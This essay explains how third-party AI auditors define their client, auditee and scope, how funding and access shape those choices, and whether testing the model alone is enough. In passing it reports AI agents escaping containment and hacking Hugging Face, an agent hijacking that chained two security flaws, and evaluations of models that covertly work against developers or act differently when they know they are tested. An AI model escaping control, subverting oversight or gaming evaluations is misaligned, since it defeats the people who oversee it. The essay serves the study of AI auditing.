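# How third-party AI auditors decide who and what they are assessing

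## What are the client, the auditee and the system under assessment?

In a third-party AI audit, an assessor independent of both the maker and the buyer examines an AI system, or an organisation that builds or uses one. The auditor compares evidence with stated requirements and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Demand comes from customers, investors, insurers and governments, who can seldom check a developer's claims themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), this is because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential and because understanding those details takes expertise.

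AI auditors borrow much of their practice from accountancy. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Directors answered for the accounts, investors relied on them, and the auditor stood between the two. An AI product tends to involve more parties. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product on people who may not know its name. The "client" in an audit of that product could be the party that requested the audit, the one that pays for it, the one that must answer for the findings, or the one that wants to know the result. The auditor also has to decide what the conclusion is about.

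### Who asks, who answers and who relies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the audit client as the "organization or person requesting an audit" and the auditee as the "organization as a whole or parts thereof being audited" in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of ISO 19011. In an internal audit, the two can be the same body. For external audits, ISO lists regulators, contracting parties and existing or potential customers among the possible clients.

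Neither definition depends on who pays. A regulator can request an audit that the auditee pays for, so the payer is a separate role, and who pays can affect the auditor's independence. The auditee is always an organisation. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run itself, and allows their use for other audits if the auditor gives special thought to the competence needed and the objectives. Someone auditing a model under these terms still needs an organisation as the auditee, because a model cannot open its records, explain a decision or agree to fix a fault.

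Accountants use a different set of terms when they check something other than past financial results, such as a greenhouse gas statement. The terms come from *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that is usually cited as ISAE 3000 (Revised). The Accountant reports that the IAASB has since amended the standard to match new ethics rules on relying on outside experts.

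Every engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The practitioner does the checking. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. The intended users are the people who the practitioner expects will use the report. There may also be a separate engaging party, who agrees the terms with the practitioner. The IAASB restricts how far one body may double up:

- The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user.
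- The responsible party can also be the engaging party, which is the common case of a company that hires its own auditor.
- The responsible party can be one of the intended users but not the only one. If nobody else will read the report, the parties may still follow the standard's principles, but the report must then restrict its own use to the responsible party.

An assurance report is meant to raise the confidence of someone other than the organisation being examined. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, therefore says that when a company plans to publish a report and cannot name its readers, the practitioner should accept the work only if a typical reader can be identified. Otherwise, there may be no way to tell whether the criteria suit the purpose. Many AI audit reports are published on websites, where procurement officers, journalists and job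 applicants may all read them.

In assurance, the "intended users" are the readers of a report. The term can be misread in AI auditing because the users of an AI product are usually different people. For example, a recruiter who works with a screening tool but never sees the audit is a user of the product only.

| Question | ISO 19011 | ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the work? | Audit client | Engaging party |
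| Who pays? | No defined term | No defined term |
| Who answers for what the auditor examines? | Auditee | Responsible party |
| Who relies on the result? | No defined term | Intended users |
| What is the conclusion about? | Management system | Underlying subject matter |

### What the conclusion is about

The system under assessment is whatever the auditor's conclusion describes. The IAASB's equivalent, the "underlying subject matter", can be an entity's performance, a facility's physical capacity, an internal control process, or behaviour such as compliance with regulation. An AI auditor's conclusion can likewise be about a model's scores on a set of tests, a company's procedure for approving releases, or whether an employer's use of a product complied with the law last year.

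An auditor's conclusion can also be about someone else's measurement. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, another party measures the subject against the criteria and the auditor checks the result, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring. For example, a software vendor might state that its product makes errors on 3% of documents. An auditor who checks the vendor's arithmetic, test documents and records can conclude that the statement is fair. An auditor who collects documents and runs the product on them reaches a conclusion about the product itself. Readers who see only the word "audited" on the vendor's website can't tell which kind of engagement it was, and they depend much more on how the vendor chose its test if it was an attestation.

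ISO defines the scope as the "extent and boundaries of an audit" and expects it to cover locations, functions, organisational units, activities and processes, as well as the period. The scope of an AI audit must also cover at least the version of the model and the settings around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting models and the software around them, and people change how they use the systems.

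ISO defines criteria as the "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared". These can be laws, contracts, industry standards or an organisation's own policies. Choosing them matters as much as choosing the subject. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by counting repeat purchases within three months, so the two may reach different conclusions about the same business. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations, such as "The tool is fair". An auditor could test "The tool passes men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart", though whether that is a relevant or complete measure of fairness is open to argument.

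Assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion should give the people who rely on it. The IAASB recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company has complied, in all material respects, with the law in question. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the result negatively, reporting that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. A hurried reader could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. The IAASB treats criteria that are unsuitable for one level as unsuitable for both.

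### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish "evaluation" from "audit", terms that people in AI often use interchangeably. They define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. They use "assessment" for work that involves either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

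A research group that runs a new model through a benchmark and publishes the score has carried out an evaluation. The evaluation becomes part of an audit once someone compares the score with a requirement and takes responsibility for a conclusion. The difference is easy to miss because a published score looks like a verdict even when its publisher has set no pass mark.

ISO separately classifies audits by who carries them out. A first-party audit is done by the organisation itself or by someone acting on its behalf. Second-party audits are done by parties with an interest in the organisation, such as its customers, or by people acting for them. Third-party audits are done by independent auditing organisations, such as certification bodies, or by government agencies and regulators.

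On these definitions, an outside auditor is not necessarily a third party. A consultancy that a developer hires to run its internal audit is doing first-party work. If a hospital hires the same consultancy to inspect a software supplier, ISO would class the audit as second-party, because the consultancy acts for a customer. But under the IAASB's definition, the hospital's case would count as a three-party relationship if the consultancy meets the independence rules, because it has a practitioner (the consultancy), a responsible party (the supplier) and an intended user (the hospital). The term "third-party" therefore doesn't reliably show what kind of engagement took place, so it helps to ask who requested the work and for whom.

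### Governance, model and application

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and colleagues divide such audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the procedures, lines of responsibility and risk management of the organisation that designs and distributes a model. A model audit examines the model itself before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

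The layers call for different evidence. Mökander and colleagues describe governance audits as process-oriented, and model and application audits as performance-oriented. In his wider review of the field, Mökander explains that technology-oriented auditors give a system different inputs and assess its outputs, while process-oriented auditors assess whether a provider's quality management is adequate. He found that the two groups of researchers seldom talk to each other. Each approach can miss problems the other would catch. A company with careful procedures can still release a model that fails for some group of people, and a company whose model does well in tests may have no way of noticing when a later version does worse.

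Mökander and colleagues therefore hold that the three audits give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Mökander's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, presents the outputs of audits at one level as inputs to audits at the others. This is a proposal for how auditing should work, and it is demanding to follow in a market where different clients commission audits of the different layers at different times. The boundaries between the layers are also less clear than their names suggest. *Auditing large language models* allows that companies further down the chain could undergo governance audits too. An application audit might assess either the product as its maker ships it or the product as one customer has set it up.

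### One hiring tool, several audits

For example, a developer might train a general-purpose language model and sell access to it. A vendor builds a CV-screening tool on the model, adding instructions, a scoring scale and an interface for recruiters. An employer buys the tool, decides what score earns an interview, and runs its applications through it. The applicants probably never see their scores.

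Brundage and colleagues define a developer as a company that trains models from scratch or significantly extends their capabilities, for example by further training or by adding tool use. A vendor that only writes instructions for an existing model would probably not be a developer under this definition, but one that retrains the model on a million past hiring decisions might be. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Any of the three companies, or an outsider, could be a client.

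| Client | Auditee | System under assessment | Criteria | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | One version of the model | Developer's published safety claims | Vendors and other customers |
| Vendor | Vendor | Screening tool as shipped | Vendor's claims about accuracy and equal treatment | Employers choosing a tool |
| Employer | Vendor | Vendor's testing and update procedures | Contract between the two | Employer |
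| Employer | Employer | A year's use of the tool in hiring | Employment law | Regulator, applicants |
| Regulator | Employer | Hiring decisions, including recruiters' overrides | Discrimination law | Regulator, courts, applicants |

The first auditor may be able to conclude that the model refuses dangerous requests as often as the developer claims, but that reveals almost nothing about how the model ranks nurses. The second auditor can draw conclusions about how the system ranks nurses, but only for the CVs used in the test. The third learns whether the vendor would notice a problem after an update, but may not learn whether there is one now. New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses such a tool and places that duty on the employer, though the figures in the audit may come from elsewhere.

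Two honest audits of the same tool can produce very different results. In an invented example, a vendor tests its tool on the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and counts a score of 50 or more as a pass. It passes 500 men and 480 women, so women pass at 0.96 times the men's rate. An employer using the tool has few interview slots, so it sets the pass mark at 85. From an identical pool, 100 men and 60 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.60. The model and the tool are unchanged, and both auditors' calculations are correct. The results differ because the vendor's auditor assessed the product at a threshold of 50, while the employer's auditor assessed a particular use of it at 85.

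The choice of auditee also determines whose records the auditor can open. An employer is responsible for its hiring decisions, but it may have no documents about how the developer trained the model or when the vendor last changed the instructions. ICAEW expects the practitioner to secure access to the responsible party and, where applicable, to external parties, which here could mean a developer and a vendor that never signed the engagement letter. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. That seems too strong for some conclusions, since an auditor with the employer's complete records can work out last year's selection rates without knowing anything about the model's training. But a claim about the future, such as that the tool will go on treating applicants alike after the developer's next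 release, does depend on an audit of the model. The IAASB says that a practitioner's conclusion on a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement and gives no view on whether the process will keep working.

Applicants appear in the table only as people who rely on the result. They could commission an audit through a union or a campaign group, but would have no right to the employer's files. Researchers can test an employer without its files, using a method that social scientists also call an audit. In the best-known case, as Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs that were alike except for the name, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The method doesn't need the auditee's consent, so researchers could use it on the employer in this example. They would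 learn whether the name affects who gets an interview, but could not tell from the callbacks alone whether the cause was the developer's model, the vendor's instructions, the employer's threshold or a recruiter who overrode the score.

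## Who commissions the assessment, and what does that do to its scope?

Researchers who send fictitious CVs to an employer choose their own question, start when they like and publish what they find, but they never see the employer's files. Anyone who wants to look inside an AI company usually has to give the company a say in what they examine, for how long, and what the public learns, in return for access to some of its systems. How much say the company gets depends partly on who commissions and pays for the work.

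### Five arrangements in use

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as confidential and individually negotiated, which lets developers influence scope, timing and publication. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the assessor was. Assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for future contracts and early access to models, so they may soften findings without being asked.

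Some assessors rely on philanthropists for money instead, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. An assessor with its own funds can turn down a job and choose its own methods, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account (METR, 2026).

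Auditors that refuse payment can still have other ties to the companies they assess. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that free use of companies' computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with AI company staff. AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits for using the models of several, including Google DeepMind.

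A short deadline can narrow the scope even when both sides agree on what to examine. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. It cut back its planned assessment to fit, but then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a standard from an association of assessors called the AI Evaluator Forum, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. SecureBio disclosed the gap itself. NPR quotes another research group's estimate that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

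Some laws oblige the auditee to hire an assessor, as New York City's does for hiring tools. How much control the auditee keeps over the scope depends on how detailed the law is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but signatories gain a presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so the developer and its assessor have to work it out between them.

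Public institutes have tested models under voluntary agreements, with deeper access than most private assessors get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. The team first judged the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked in about half of the team's attempts and could have given an attacker control of the systems the agent could reach in that session. Testers who had questioned only the underlying model would probably have missed this, because the attack depended on the software around it.

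The developer still decides what to do with the result. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim objected in April 2026 that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should decide whether a model is safe to release. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced an earlier American scheme in 2025 that gave developers even more discretion. They could take jointly designed tests and then choose whether to share their scores with the government institute.

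Uninvited auditors choose their own scope and decide what to publish, but they can test only what the public can access. Brundage and colleagues note that testers using a public interface face tight query limits, and that providers swap in weaker versions of a model at busy times without notice. For some questions, uninvited testers are better placed than invited ones. For example, testing whether a company detects misuse spread across several ordinary accounts requires the company to treat those accounts as ordinary. The main obstacle is that such tests may break the terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith researchers.

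| Arrangement | Scope | Timing | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Negotiated, with the auditee choosing the assessor | Often the auditee's release date | Auditee decides | Set by contract |
| Philanthropic funder pays | Assessor proposes, auditee must agree for non-public material | Often the auditee's release date | Auditee decides | Set by the access agreement |
| Law obliges auditee to hire | Lawmakers set a minimum, the parties settle the rest | Lawmakers can set a deadline | As the law specifies, otherwise negotiated | Law may require it |
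| Public institute tests | Institute and developer agree | Before or after release, by agreement | Developer decides, if the agreement is voluntary | Institute publishes little, with the UK's a partial exception |
| Outsiders test uninvited | Tester | Tester | Public products only | Tester |

### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR sent two employees and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to CNBC, METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. The investigators at first had two days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two further invitations brought the total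 to six days, and that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators.

METR's findings, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher soon after, put pressure on the companies to give outsiders longer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord at the White House, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open who would pay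 the assessors, what they would see and whom they would report to.

Anthropic began with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and chose to pay Accenture directly because of the urgency. It wrote on its blog that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

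The arrangement with METR came a month later and is much more specific. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, for fear of losing trade secrets.

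Anthropic is building three tiers of third-party assessors, with different levels of access and publication rights. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

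METR has since published its investigation of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. As quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR states that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers earlier in the year, said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The two exercises asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but an assessor who sees more will also see more that the company wants to keep secret, and readers then have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

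### The dismissals at OpenAI and the contracts that followed

OpenAI's staff argued over the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry while it was going on. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

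OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security officers found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app the company had not approved for this purpose. OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the firings.

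The three researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints in full. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. Greenblatt denies leaking.

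OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Later assessments could suffer even if OpenAI is right about the breach, because assessors learn what to ask for by talking to employees, and Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. The company would still have to persuade its remaining staff that they can speak to METR safely.

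On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which it linked to the White House accord.

| Assessor | System under assessment | Limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
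| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length the announcements that set out the terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI. Some of the terms protect Apollo. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo will also test four stated claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. Testing stated claims makes its work closer to an audit than a general search for problems would be.

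Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They assess only models, training runs and sets of tests, so the company's conduct is outside their scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles what ISO would call a first-party audit, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

Zvi's main complaint, which other critics share, is that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive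 conversation. This gives staff a clear rule, which Korbak had wanted, but it also prevents an employee from raising a complaint about OpenAI with Apollo in private. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Does payment narrow the scope?

OpenAI limited the scope of METR's inquiry, which began with two days on site, even though METR took no money from the company. At Anthropic, METR has the widest rights of any assessor, and it says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, has narrower rights. These are only a handful of cases, and METR's reputation may explain its terms better than its funding does.

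Financial auditing has a longer record than AI auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites empirical work showing that financial dependence systematically biases auditors towards conclusions that suit management. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The other standard example is credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and according to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor.

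In both cases payment distorted the verdict. Neither is direct evidence about scope, because the client had little freedom to change what was assessed. Enron's auditors had to give an opinion on the company's accounts, and the agencies had to rate the loans they were given. An AI developer can often choose whether the subject is one training run, a chapter of a report or the whole company. The same commercial pressure would probably affect that choice too, and it would be harder to spot. An auditor who approves false accounts may eventually face a scandal, but one who agrees to a narrow question and answers it correctly has made no error for anyone to point to later.

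Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards mostly adapted from finance. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and others on the team should disclose theirs. People moving between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period, although a recent employee might still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Firms should keep assurance strictly separate from consulting; Accenture's two roles at Anthropic would strain this rule. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Fees should never depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this rule is too weak alone, because an auditor can still fear losing future work or access.

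Brundage and colleagues also want no single client to provide a material share of an auditor's revenue. In other fields the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%, but only six companies signed the September accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier auditing may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other work.

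### Licensed verifiers and pooled funds

Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, wants governments to create a market of independent verification organisations. Governments would set safety outcomes and license the verifiers. Developers could opt in and choose a verifier, and those that passed would receive partial protection from liability. A verifier whose clients fell short could lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". He also argues that independent verifiers would separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them.

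In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with licensed verifiers as a key provision. Fathom helped draft it. In September, California's governor signed two related bills, one setting up a framework for verifiers and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks Fathom's design repeats that of the rating agencies. Those agencies also had government approval, but that didn't help because the penalty for a faulty rating came years later and never threatened the firm, while strictness drove customers away at once. He expects verifiers to settle at the minimum the government defines and then compete on speed and price. The threat of punishment doesn't reassure him either, because the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid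 only a $745,000 fine, and governments have been reluctant to let another large accounting firm collapse as Andersen did.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition that Fathom counts on to improve the science of testing. He is right that verifiers can't compete for clients who have no choice, but they could compete for a larger share of assigned work if the regulator re-examined a sample of their audits and rewarded the verifiers whose findings held up. The regulator would need the skill to check those audits, and private verifiers are appealing partly because they spare government from having to build that skill.

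Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers keep paying for assessments but no longer choose their assessors. Developers would put perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Brundage has raised a similar rule, under which auditees can pay for an audit but not select the auditor. In their paper, Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They recommend no particular model because few studies have tested the alternatives.

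A fund would help assessors reach independent verdicts, since none would lose its income by displeasing one developer, but it wouldn't by itself get them access. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a voluntary fund could enforce this only against companies that had agreed to it, and a company that disliked the terms could stay out.

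## Is it enough to assess the model?

An assessor with secure funding and full access would still have to choose what to test. OpenAI's four assessors all concentrate on its models, but most people use a model only as part of a product, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a CV-screening tool. Whether a finding about the model is enough depends on the claim the auditor wants to support, though auditors have good reasons to start there.

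### Why auditors choose the model

The developer controls the model, so the developer can act on what an auditor finds. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a market in which a few companies supply models that other firms build into millions of products. An auditor who assessed those products one at a time would keep finding the same faults, and the product makers could only work around them. If the developer retrains the model, every product that moves to the new version gets the fix. This advantage is smaller for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't replace the copies already in use.

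Testing the model separately also helps to find the cause of a problem. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) draws on a distinction from earlier work by Barocas and colleagues between tests of a whole system, which reveal harm, and tests of its components, which help to explain it. In the hiring example, an audit of the employer might find that women pass far less often than men. The employer would then need a separate test of the model to learn whether to change the supplier or the pass mark.

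Results for models are easier to compare than results for products. If two models answer the same questions under the same settings, any lasting difference in their scores comes from the models. Differences between products' scores may also come from their instructions, search tools and users. Governments care about this because they want to compare results across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes joint work by nine countries and the European Union on common ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

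Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system to several interacting agents brings in "a lot more sources of variance". Suppose the model's own randomness, changing web search results and a second agent's replies each add the same amount of variance to a score, independently of one another. A single result then has three times the variance it had for the model alone, so an evaluator needs three times as many runs to estimate the average with the same precision. In practice the sources also interact, which makes the total variance harder to predict.

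Reuel's point is about the cost and accuracy of measurement, and it doesn't settle which subject is better to assess. Customers are exposed to the variance too, so an auditor who removes it gets a steadier measurement of something customers don't use. Reuel also sees problems with model evaluation, saying that researchers have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

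The worst-case argument applies to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that plans to use careful prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". If the model still can't do the dangerous task after that, a product that adds refusals and filters to the same model probably can't either.

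But a product may add abilities as well as restrictions. It can connect the model to private data, let it act on a user's accounts or have several copies work together. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, worked through the software around the model. Tests without safeguards therefore show something close to the worst case only if the testers also give the model everything a product or a determined attacker would.

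### Which model?

A product name such as GPT-5.5 isn't specific enough to identify what an auditor tested. Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training, and the one an outside tester receives before release may not be the one customers get. The auditor needs to record the exact checkpoint and, if the release version differs, either repeat the tests or explain why the result should carry over.

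The auditor must also specify the setup around the checkpoint. Language models usually run with a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message. Models that carry out tasks also run inside a scaffold, the software that passes them tasks, lets them use tools and decides when they have finished. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores mix up "what the model can do, and what the scaffold lets it do". The study ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under three scaffolds each, using the same tasks from the first two levels of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. An auditor could use the same design to find out how much a score depends on the scaffold before attributing it to the model.

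Testers' effort affects the score as well. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* points to METR's work on time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. METR acknowledges that better elicitation, meaning more skilful efforts to draw out a model's abilities, can make a very large difference, and it treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. If a tester gets a model to complete a task, an auditor can conclude that the model can do it, but a failure shows only that these prompts, tools and hours of work weren't enough. Companies that want to call a model safe because it lacks an ability have to rely on such failures, so the strength of their evidence depends on the testers' effort.

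Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could get from it if the safeguards failed or a thief stole the weights, while testing with them on shows how well they work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes adversarial testing as structured attempts to get around safeguards with techniques that malicious users might use. Neither result can replace the other, because a model that scores low with safeguards on may be weak, or it may be capable and well guarded.

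Even a fully specified model can behave differently when its instructions change, which is the main claim of *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026). The study held three models fixed and gave each one 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four different system prompts, producing 60 transcripts per model. One system prompt had the model simply answer the question, while another had it propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm or redirect it. Some of the 15 prompts were decoys that already contained everything the model needed, to check whether the instructions led to unnecessary clarifying questions. With so few prompts, the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of how much system prompts matter in general.

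The test itself is another condition that can affect the result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, the result can depend on how much the test looks like a test, which a careful description of the checkpoint and its settings can leave out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. He also thinks the findings can be very meaningful, and that there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks for very long-term goals.

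An auditor might describe the subject as "the release checkpoint of 3 June, with a code tool, no system prompt, refusals trained away and ten attempts per task". That is precise enough for another tester to repeat the assessment. But almost no customer will run the model this way, so the auditor has to decide whether the conclusion is about the model's abilities or about the risk to customers.

### How much access, data and computing power?

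Developers often refuse to let outsiders see inside their models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks trained to do the auditor's job, and varied what each probe could see, how many of the model's responses it was given, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained.

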